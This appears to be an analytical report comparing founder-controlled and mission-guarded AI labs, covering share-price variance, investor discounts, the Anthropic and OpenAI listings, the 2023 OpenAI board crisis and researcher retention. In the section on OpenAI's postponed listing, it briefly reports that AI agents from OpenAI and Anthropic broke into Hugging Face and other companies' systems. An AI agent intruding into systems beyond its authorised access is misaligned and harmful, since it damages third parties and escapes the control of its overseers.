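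Adams and Ferreira found that nearly all of the early premium came from companies with a founder younger than 49 in a top job. Meta had such a founder when it listed in 2012, but the company is now past the age at which the discount usually appears. Musk was in his mid-fifties when SpaceX listed in June 2026. Anthropic, whose chief executive is in his early forties, is the best match among listed AI developers, but it also has its trust, so the finding does not clearly support either side. Cremers and colleagues warn that high demand for a company's shares may lead to both a high price and unequal votes, without the votes causing the price. This applies strongly to AI companies, which investors have been eager to buy.

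### Why the best performer may be founder-run

Groups that have to agree tend to compromise, which rules out brilliant decisions as well as terrible ones. Adams and colleagues therefore expected companies with powerful chief executives to have more variable results. If so, a company run by one powerful person may be more likely to come first even if it is no better on average.

The researchers tested this on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. A chief executive counted as more powerful if he had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or combined the top job titles. They compared each company's average monthly stock return, adjusted for market movements, in the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives and the fifth with the least powerful. The standard deviation of these returns, a measure of their spread, was 1.4% in the first group and 0.7%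 in the second, and the best and worst performers both had powerful chief executives.

The effect of such a difference on who comes first can be calculated. Suppose there are four checked labs and four founder-run labs with the same average quality, and that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The standard deviation is 1 for the checked labs and 2 for the founder-run labs. With four labs in a group, the expected best is:

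expected best = average + 1.03 × standard deviation

The factor of 1.03 is the average of the highest of four random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best checked lab is therefore expected to be 1.03 above the average, and the best founder-run lab 2.06 above it. The worst labs are expected to be equally far below it.

The third column of the table uses a smaller difference in spread from the same study. After adjusting for industry, size, age and other factors, a company's monthly return was about 18% further from its expected value when a founder was in charge.

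| | Four checked labs, standard deviation 1 | Four founder-run labs, standard deviation 1.18 | Four founder-run labs, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best | +1.03 | +1.21 | +2.06 |
| Expected worst | −1.03 | −1.21 | −2.06 |
| Chance that the best of all eight labs is founder-run | – | 57% | 74% |
| Chance that at least one of the four is more than 3 below average | 0.5% | 2.2% | 24% |

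With the larger spread, founder-run labs could be worse on average by 1.03, about one standard deviation of the checked labs, and the best founder-run lab would still be expected to match the best checked lab. A founder-run lab in first place would therefore be weak evidence that checks slow the others down, since it might just be a lucky member of a group that usually does worse.

Because its results vary more, a founder-run lab comes first 57% of the time, against 50% if governance made no difference, but the chance of at least one extreme failure is about four times as high. If the industry rewards only the leader, investors may welcome the extra variability, while people who would suffer from a lab's worst mistake have reason to want less of it.

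Equal averages are an assumption, and in the 1990s data, founder-led companies also had higher profits and valuations on average, which would strengthen the case for founders. The doubled standard deviation is less reliable because it comes from a comparison that did not adjust for industry or company age, and young technology companies have volatile share prices whoever runs them.

Other research suggests that leaders matter less than this. Board Agenda (2021) reports a study by Bris and Zargari which found that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in stock returns. In the example, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 for the checked labs and 4 for the more variable founder-run ones. If leaders contribute 0.02 of the checked labs' variance, they would have to contribute 3.02 of the founder-run labs' variance for founder control alone to explain the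 difference. An average over many companies could hide a few leaders with enormous influence, but a 150-fold difference is hard to believe, so most of the extra spread probably has other causes.

Removing a start-up's founder may increase risk. Venture capitalists can push a company to gamble on very fast growth, and losing a charismatic founder can unsettle other investors, according to strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*. The risk depends on who checks the founder's power. Venture capitalists profit if a gamble succeeds spectacularly, but Anthropic's trustees have less reason to want one because they have no financial stake.

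### How far the findings apply to AI labs

The biggest obstacle is that most of these studies compare founders with hired managers, while the AI dispute is about whether anyone can overrule the founder. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are co-founders, so Fahlenbrach would count Anthropic and OpenAI as founder-led, just like Meta, and the higher returns he found cannot favour Meta over the other two. All three would also score one out of two on Wasserman's measure, because each has a co-founder as chief executive and a board on which founders and managers hold a minority of the seats. His measure works for start-ups, where holding board seats usually determines who is in charge, but it leaves out Zuckerberg's power to replace the people in those seats.

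Unequal votes are also a rough guide to founder control. In nearly 60% of American companies that listed with two classes of shares between 1988 and 2017, the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes, according to research that Adams and Ferreira cite. This may be one reason they find no evidence that chief executives of such companies stay longer in office. Among 79 more recent cases, most of them venture-backed technology companies, boards replaced the chief executive or accepted his resignation in 7.0% of company-years, against 7.6% at similar companies with equal votes. Neither Meta's board nor SpaceX's could keep a chief executive out of office for long against the founder's wishes.

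The older research also covered different kinds of companies, with family firms and media companies dominating the group that Gompers and colleagues studied. The share of American listings with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, and founder-led technology companies account for much of the recent growth. That makes the later research on young founders more relevant to AI, but few of the companies in it needed nearly as much money as AI labs do.

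Wasserman expected his trade-off to be strongest in businesses that need the most capital, where founders have the most reason to give up control, so it should be harsher in AI. Meta avoids the problem because its advertising business pays for much of its AI work. Musk has raised outside money without giving up his majority, perhaps because of his record. A new founder-run lab has neither advantage, although plentiful private capital has recently let more founders keep control than in the years Wasserman studied. Founder control may therefore cost a newcomer far more money than it costs an established company.

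These studies all measure companies by their value to investors, which leaves out harm to everyone else. Someone who owns shares in all eight labs in the example profits from the best one and can lose no more on the worst than the money invested in it.

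## Capital: whether investors charge for a check

Shareholders in an ordinary company have two protections against directors who waste their money. They can vote the directors out, and the directors usually own shares, so they lose money too. An investor in a lab with a mission guardian may have neither protection. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot replace its trustees, and the trustees have no stake in the company. A controlling founder removes only the power to vote directors out. SpaceX's other shareholders cannot vote Musk out, but he has a claim on about 42% of the profits and would lose heavily if the company did badly. An investor could therefore reasonably demand a higher return from a company with a guardian than from one with a controlling founder. The OpenAI Foundation falls in between, because it owns about 26% of the company but the money goes to charity rather than to its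 directors.

Investors can charge by paying less for each share, by handing over their money in stages, or by demanding a way to remove the guardian. The standard formula for valuing a company with steadily growing payouts shows the effect on price:

price = yearly payout ÷ (r − g + h)

Here r is the return investors require, g is the yearly growth of the payouts, and h is the share of the company's value investors expect to lose each year because of the guardian. Suppose r is 10% and g is 5%. Without a guardian, the company is worth 20 times its payout. If investors see a 1% chance each year that the guardian will destroy 26% of the company's value, h is 0.26% and the price falls by about 5%, to about 19 times the payout. A right to remove the guardian reduces h, because investors can step in before the damage grows. If investors believe the guardian prevents more losses than it causes,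 h is negative and they should pay more.

### The Ben & Jerry's board

In a May 2026 paper, Fried and Reiter make the fullest case that investors should worry. They count only three companies whose self-appointed guardians can override investors to pursue a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics usually complain that such guardians do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because a goal such as benefiting society is too broad for a company to tie their pay to it, and investors cannot dismiss them for pursuing it badly. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

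After Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it controlled the brand's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats on the independent board, and the other nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says that in 2008 its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

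In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories it occupies. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business in both places. The directors had wanted sales in the territories to stop, but Zinger ended up in a stronger position than before, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

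The harm to the board's cause is easier to establish than the harm to investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in July 2021, out of about $150 billion. But it published disappointing results that week, and the headline of the news report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall blames rising commodity prices. The pension funds' sales look too small to explain much of it. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company. Unilever certainly spent legal fees and management time on the dispute, and Fried and Reiter suggest that the dispute may have contributed to its decision to separate its ice-cream business.

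That separation created the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which removed the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, and former directors have challenged the changes in court. The directors were supposed to choose their own successors, but an owner who could rewrite the bylaws got rid of them. Unless the former directors win, this also supports the common complaint that guardians are weak.

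### OpenAI in 2023 as a second case

Fried and Reiter interpret Altman's dismissal the same way. OpenAI's nonprofit directors fully controlled its for-profit arm, and the company had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft, which owned 49% of the arm, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did. When an executive told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Altman returned after most of the staff threatened to quit, and all but one of the original directors left the board. Some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to found rival companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may be less safe as a result.

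This case is weaker than the first. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal. If so, the same dispute could have happened at a company without a mission. The claim about safety is a guess, because nobody can compare today's OpenAI with one whose board had not dismissed him.

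The losses that investors risked also never materialised. Before Altman's dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to press reports, the sale went through in early 2024, within three months of the crisis, at a similar valuation of at least $80 billion. Investors may have thought the risk was small, or that it had gone because the directors who dismissed Altman had left.

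### How much two crises can prove

Ben & Jerry's independent board went 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI's arrangement went about four. Anthropic's trust has gone three years without one. That is two crises in 28 years, or about 7% a year, but with so few events a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 26%. If each crisis cost investors 6% of the company's value, roughly the whole fall in Unilever's shares, the formula above gives a discount of about 8%, with a range of 1% to 24%. Fried and Reiter's evidence is therefore consistent with a discount too small to notice or one large enough to put off many investors. A guardian in charge of a whole company could also do far more damage than one in charge of an ice-cream brand.

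Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which have both outside investors and a controlling trust or foundation, because the missions of those bodies fit well with investors' interests. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because they lack outside investors. This is reasonable, but it limits the sample to companies where they already saw a sharp conflict between mission and investors. An investor in an AI lab has to decide whether a safety mission creates the same conflict. A delay that prevents an accident protects shareholders as well as the public, which was not true of the Ben & Jerry's boycott. But if a delay only hands customers to a rival, investors lose in much the same way as Unilever's did.

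### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic and include a kill switch. According to them, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it has chosen. The trust's designers wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the trustees could agree on amendments with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. They said a supermajority of stockholders could also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

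The threshold rises over time and is not public, and Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that the clause's full details were still undisclosed. Large private investors could presumably ask to see the figure before buying, but outsiders cannot judge how easy the clause would be to use. Fried and Reiter think the clause harms the mission even if it is never used, because trustees who know that investors can remove them are more likely to do too little.

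It is unclear whether the clause survived Anthropic's listing. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, describes provisions that would apply if the trust's special share no longer existed. Anthropic said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, says the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but does not specify them. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties.

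Public shareholders probably cannot use such a clause alone. If it counts general votes, the founders' 50.1% leaves everyone else with 49.9%, less than even a simple majority. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock but have no general vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. This fits thezvi's reading of the prospectus, in which founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, people inside the company now control the kill switch, and public investors lack the protection that Fried and Reiter consider the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

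### What OpenAI's investors demanded in 2025

OpenAI's investors cared at least as much about a limit on their profits as about the guardian. From 2019 the for-profit arm capped investors' returns at a multiple of what they had put in, and any surplus went to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI argued that investors providing the amounts it needed wanted conventional shares and a less unusual structure. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the change as necessary, but its investors' contracts support the claim. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment and disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year.

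A condition worth $20 billion is the clearest evidence that investors put a price on OpenAI's old structure. That structure combined a profit cap with nonprofit control, and OpenAI removed only the cap. Earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out charitable grants, with little say over the business, according to Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed. OpenAI dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The October restructuring gave investors ordinary shares without a cap and left the nonprofit in control. SoftBank accepted these terms and paid in full in December.

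SoftBank's payment shows that it was willing to accept nonprofit control of OpenAI, but not that this control had no effect on the price. SoftBank had agreed its price in the spring, when the deal valued OpenAI at $300 billion. By October other investors were valuing the company at $500 billion, so SoftBank would have been foolish to walk away. The later valuation is better evidence, because those investors set their price after OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Even so, there is no valuation of OpenAI without nonprofit control to compare it with.

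Investors may also have decided that the Foundation would rarely act. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill thinks such directors will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried and Reiter, however, think a repeat of 2023 remains possible because the Foundation kept its powers over the company, including a veto on major transactions. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, which slightly reduces the overlap between the two boards.

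### Why OpenAI's share sale slipped to 2027

In late 2025 OpenAI was considering a listing that could raise at least $60 billion and value it at up to $1 trillion. It might have filed as early as the second half of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Altman has since postponed the listing, probably to 2027. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform developers use to share AI models, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

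OpenAI's governance cannot explain the delay by itself, because the Foundation's formal powers had not changed since October 2025, when preparations were already under way. The fall in technology shares in the autumn of 2026 is a more plausible explanation. By 19 November the Nasdaq was down more than 11% since early October. But Anthropic, which also has a body that can check its management, sold its shares in the same market.

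Safety is therefore the most likely reason for the delay, and it fits the timing in WGCU's account. Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems that year, but its listing went ahead. One difference is that California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the week of Anthropic's listing. California's attorney general also helped set the terms of OpenAI's structure, so any attempt to loosen the Foundation's powers before a listing would involve a state that is suing the company. OpenAI's structure may lengthen the delay in that way, but the trouble began with the agents, and a founder-controlled lab would also have had to decide when to sell shares after such an attack.

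### What Anthropic's listing shows

In June 2026 Axios suggested that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some investors to discount its stock, and thought that this status mattered more than OpenAI's foundation. Fried and Reiter rank the two the other way, treating OpenAI's guardians as the bigger risk. Anthropic warned investors in a draft prospectus that decisions made for its mission "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", The Straits Times reported. It also warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely the risks are.

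Anthropic had aimed to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each, but on 18 November it announced that it had sold 956 million at $83, raising about $79.3 billion before fees. Its founders sold about 23 million more, which brought the total to $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, said the firm had asked for $5 billion of the stock, its largest request in twenty years.

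The trust may have lowered Anthropic's share price even though the shares were priced above the range. Anthropic had published its governance arrangements in October, before its bankers set the range, so the $70 to $78 would already have included any discount for the trust. The higher final price shows only that demand beat the bankers' expectations for a company with a trust. The first-day rise doesn't rule out a discount either, and it was close to normal, since first-day gains on American listings have averaged a little under 20% since 1980.

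Anthropic also arranged to place $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These may be Class N shares, which are held mainly by strategic partners, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If so, the companies paid billions for stock that gives them no say over the board. But they also sell computing power or chips to Anthropic. Under a deal in November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity. A supplier can profit from such orders even if the shares do badly, so its willingness to buy is weak evidence of what an ordinary investor would pay.

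The $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June is a poor measure of the cost of a trust, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and it listed in a different market. Its shares started at $135, rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 in November, five months after the listing. Anthropic's shares had traded for only one day by then.

### How much a lower price would have cost Anthropic

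If the trust lowered the offer price by 5%, the shares would have sold for $83 ÷ 0.95, or $87.37, without it, and the same 956 million shares would have raised about $4.2 billion more. The table repeats the calculation for other discounts. Its last column uses the formula from the start of this section and gives the annual loss investors would have to expect to justify each discount.

| Assumed discount | Price without the trust | Money lost on 956 million shares | Yearly expected loss that would justify it |
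|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83.84 | $0.8bn | 0.05% |
| 5% | $87.37 | $4.2bn | 0.26% |
| 10% | $92.22 | $8.8bn | 0.56% |
| 20% | $103.75 | $19.8bn | 1.25% |

A loss of $4.2 billion is about 3% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. It is also less than a third of the $13.5 billion that the company gave up by pricing the shares below their first-day close (956 million × $14.17). Without the 5% discount, Anthropic could have raised the same $79.3 billion by selling 48 million fewer shares, or about 0.26% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. The cost is small because Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself. A lab that had to sell half of itself to pay for its computers would lose almost ten times as large a share of the company to the same discount. A check is therefore most expensive for a young lab that needs a lot of money while its valuation is still low.

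### Why the listing cannot isolate the trust's effect

Anthropic gave its founders 50.1% of the general vote when it listed. According to The Information, they had never had extra votes before, and the purpose was to protect them from outside shareholders. The price of $83 reflects both the founders' votes and the trust, so a 5% discount caused by one would look the same as a 5% discount caused by the other. Their effects could also cancel out. Cremers and colleagues found that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more when they list, and a 5% gain from the founders' votes would have hidden almost all of a 5% loss from the trust. Before the listing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) also combined founder control and the future of the trust into a single governance score.

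Anthropic's earlier valuations avoid this problem, because the trust existed then and the founders' extra votes did not. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and at about $350 billion two months later. Its valuation was just under $1 trillion when it filed to go public in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. The trust did not stop investors from valuing the company more than five times as highly within a year, but growth that fast would hide a 5% or even 20% discount for the trust.

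Existing shareholders had to approve the founders' votes before the listing, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September. The listing went ahead with the new votes in place, so enough shareholders evidently agreed. Perhaps they thought founders would protect their money better than trustees acting alone, or did not want to delay a listing that would make them a lot of money.

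Trading in Anthropic's shares could eventually provide better evidence. If the trustees replaced a director against management's wishes, or a court limited their powers, the change in the share price that day, adjusted for the overall market's movement, would give a rough estimate of how much investors discount the shares because of the trust.

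## Talent: whether researchers prefer checked or founder-run labs

Investors who dislike a lab's governance can refuse to buy its shares or pay less for them, but researchers who dislike it can take what they know to a rival. Few people know how to train the most capable models, and every lab wants to hire them.

### What researchers weigh

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as pay, and that ideological differences between labs can matter as much as pay. A check on the chief executive could affect pay, computing power, mission and influence in different ways.

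Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares, so a check that lowers the share price also lowers her pay. Suppose she is due $4 million in shares over the next few years. If the check lowers their price by 5%, she loses $200,000, which the lab could make up with a bonus. A crisis at the lab would cost her far more, because she may depend on it for both her salary and most of her savings, while an investor can spread money over many companies.

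A check affects computing power mainly through money, because a lab that raises less can buy fewer chips. A check could also help some researchers if the body exercising it insists that managers give part of the computing power to safety work they would otherwise neglect.

A check may attract people who worry about careless development, because it makes a lab's promises harder to abandon. It may put off people who think the danger is exaggerated, or who expect the fastest lab to do the most good.

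Researchers who disagree with management can hope to persuade a trustee or director at a checked lab, but only Zuckerberg at Meta. However, a body that can delay a model can also delay the work of the people who built it. Boards rarely decide which project gets more staff or which papers researchers may publish, so the check may hardly affect researchers' say in their daily work.

### Five days at OpenAI

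OpenAI's staff had to choose between these motives in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day. The four relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, replaced him as interim chief executive.

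By Saturday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had lawyers preparing a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff. He testified that he did not want recruiters to hire them away (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision to fire Altman. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of anyone at OpenAI who joined him (Fortune, 2023).

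On Monday more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them "that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Fried and Reiter count 700 signatures from 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, count nearly 670 from 700. The Irish Times, in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), reported 747 of 770 by the end of the day.

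The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat. Nadella later acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others.

OpenAI's staff had a great deal of money at stake. When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive Capital was arranging a share sale at an $86 billion valuation, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. They planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other holders, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If all $1 billion had come from employees, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. Another Fortune (2023) article called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Private trading in OpenAI shares, which had valued the company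 at more than $100 billion the week before, stopped that Friday, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

Some signatories may never have meant to leave. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", and another person at the company said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Both quotations come from Business Insider, as cited in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

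A simple model shows why the board could not safely call the bluff. Suppose an employee's shares are worth *V* if everyone stays, and lose value in proportion to the fraction *q* of colleagues who leave. If a job elsewhere is worth *M* more than the salary she has now, leaving pays when:

M > V × (1 − q)

An employee with $5 million in shares and an outside offer worth $2 million gains by leaving once more than 60% of her colleagues are going. If the outside offer were worth nothing extra, she would never gain by leaving, however many others went. Microsoft's offer therefore lowered the fraction of departures at which the remaining staff would gain by leaving too, and the signatures suggested that far more than that fraction were prepared to go. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified in court that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees'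 threats". Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make 700 employees work for his successor. Staff who can leave together can effectively block a board's decision, and they have a reason to do so when that decision threatens their shares.

The staff's letter attacked the competence of the existing board and asked for two new lead independent directors, but it did not ask OpenAI to abolish the check. The directors had also explained themselves badly. Even Nadella, whose company had promised OpenAI $13 billion, said he could not get a straight answer from them. If the board had shown its evidence on the first day, it might have kept more of the staff, though the share sale would still have been in danger.

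Zuckerberg's voting control could not stop Meta's researchers from leaving together either. But staff at a founder-run lab could use the threat of a mass departure only against the founder, because nobody else can overrule him, whereas OpenAI's staff used it to protect their chief executive from the board meant to check him.

During the crisis, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, TIME reported, partly because directors chosen by Anthropic's trust also owe duties to stockholders. Those duties make a sudden dismissal less likely, but they would not stop staff from walking out if one happened. Since Anthropic's listing, staff can sell their shares on a public market, so a crisis could still lower the price but could no longer cancel a single sale that many of them were waiting for.

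### Retention and movement between labs

The most widely quoted figures come from a May 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. SignalFire (2025) measured how many employees were still at a lab at the end of their second year. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

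Zeki Data, a British firm, gave Fortune a newer analysis in August 2026. The firm tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The table combines its figures with hiring ratios that SignalFire published in August 2025, as reported by OODA Loop.

| Lab | Who can overrule the chief executive | Still there after two years | Engineers hired per departure, year to August 2025 | Research staff hired per departure |
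|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board partly chosen by a trust | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Two founders of the parent company | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | Nobody | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Differences in two-year retention do not match differences in governance. Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies meant to protect their missions, yet their retention rates differ by 13 percentage points. DeepMind, whose parent company is founder-controlled, is only two points behind Anthropic.

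Anthropic's trust also cannot explain why the people counted in its 80% retention rate joined. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that they arrived between 2021 and early 2023, and Anthropic announced the trust later in 2023. Anthropic was also small in those years. If the group contained 150 people, the margin of error would be about six points either way, so the gap between 80% and 78% could be due to chance.

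SignalFire relied on self-reported LinkedIn data. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they had not existed for the whole period, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. Its retention figures therefore provide no evidence about young founder-run labs and little about AI researchers at Meta.

The imbalance in moves between labs may partly reflect their sizes. If the 11-to-1 ratio compared total moves, and DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, a DeepMind engineer would be only about twice as likely to move to Anthropic as an Anthropic engineer would be to move to DeepMind. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-serving staff.

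Hiring ratios have a different flaw, which is that they rise when a company grows, even if its staff are no more loyal. Suppose that two labs each lose 10% of their staff a year. If one grows by 150%, it hires 16 people for every one who leaves. If the other grows by 10%, it hires two. Growth can be removed from the ratio with a little algebra:

departure rate = growth rate ÷ (hiring ratio − 1)

According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 97% a year at OpenAI. Combined with the 2025 ratios, these rates imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount in a year and OpenAI about 21%. These are rough estimates, because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios cover one. Anthropic's estimated loss is still much lower, but this compares two labs that each have a mission guardian.

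For roughly the same period, SignalFire found 2.68 engineers joining Anthropic for each one who left, while Zeki found 22. SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds and Zeki counted a narrower group of research staff, which may explain much of the difference. Both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Meta third and Google last, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that the start-ups' short histories make their retention hard to assess.

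DeepMind's decline is the best evidence against a simple link between founder control and talent. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 research staff for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had the same control over Google throughout, so their votes cannot explain the change. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons, including low morale, large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they listed. Some also resented DeepMind's shift from open-ended research to products. The lab had made it harder to publish papers, delaying some sensitive ones by six months. These complaints concern influence over daily work and have little to do with who elects Alphabet's directors.

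Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI, the labs with checks on power, together attracted 39%, almost twice Meta's share, but Meta attracted more than OpenAI.

### Pay offers and departures from founder-run labs

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI labs by offering researchers very high pay. Altman, who had an interest in making the offers sound outlandish, said that some OpenAI staff had been offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior roles came with such sums. Zuckerberg often made the offers himself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei declined to match them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI gave staff more shares, let new employees earn theirs sooner and paid retention bonuses as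 high as $1.5 million.

As with Meta's data centres, founder control may have made the spending easier, but it wasn't essential, since Microsoft also won people from DeepMind with large cash offers. Axios reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Meta still gained three people for each one who left in 2025, which suggests that the spending brought a large net gain in staff.

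Young founder-controlled labs have struggled to keep their founding teams. Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, and at least six had left by February 2026, according to press reports. One returned to OpenAI, one started an investment firm and one left because of illness. In the summer of 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Murati's Thinking Machines Lab within a year. She said being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

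These departures fit the idea that researchers dislike working under one person's control, but the labs were also new, with fewer computers than OpenAI and shares of less certain value. Co-founders tend to have unusually good offers elsewhere. Anthropic kept all seven of its founders through its listing, unlike xAI and OpenAI.

Some researchers prefer founder control when they are the founder. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence and raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. People like them may prefer to run a lab themselves whether or not their old one had a trust, so their departures are weak evidence of which kind of lab an employee would choose.

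### Researchers who resigned in protest

A lab can also lose researchers because its checks are too weak. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. He joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever also left OpenAI that May, and the company soon disbanded the safety team that the two had led.

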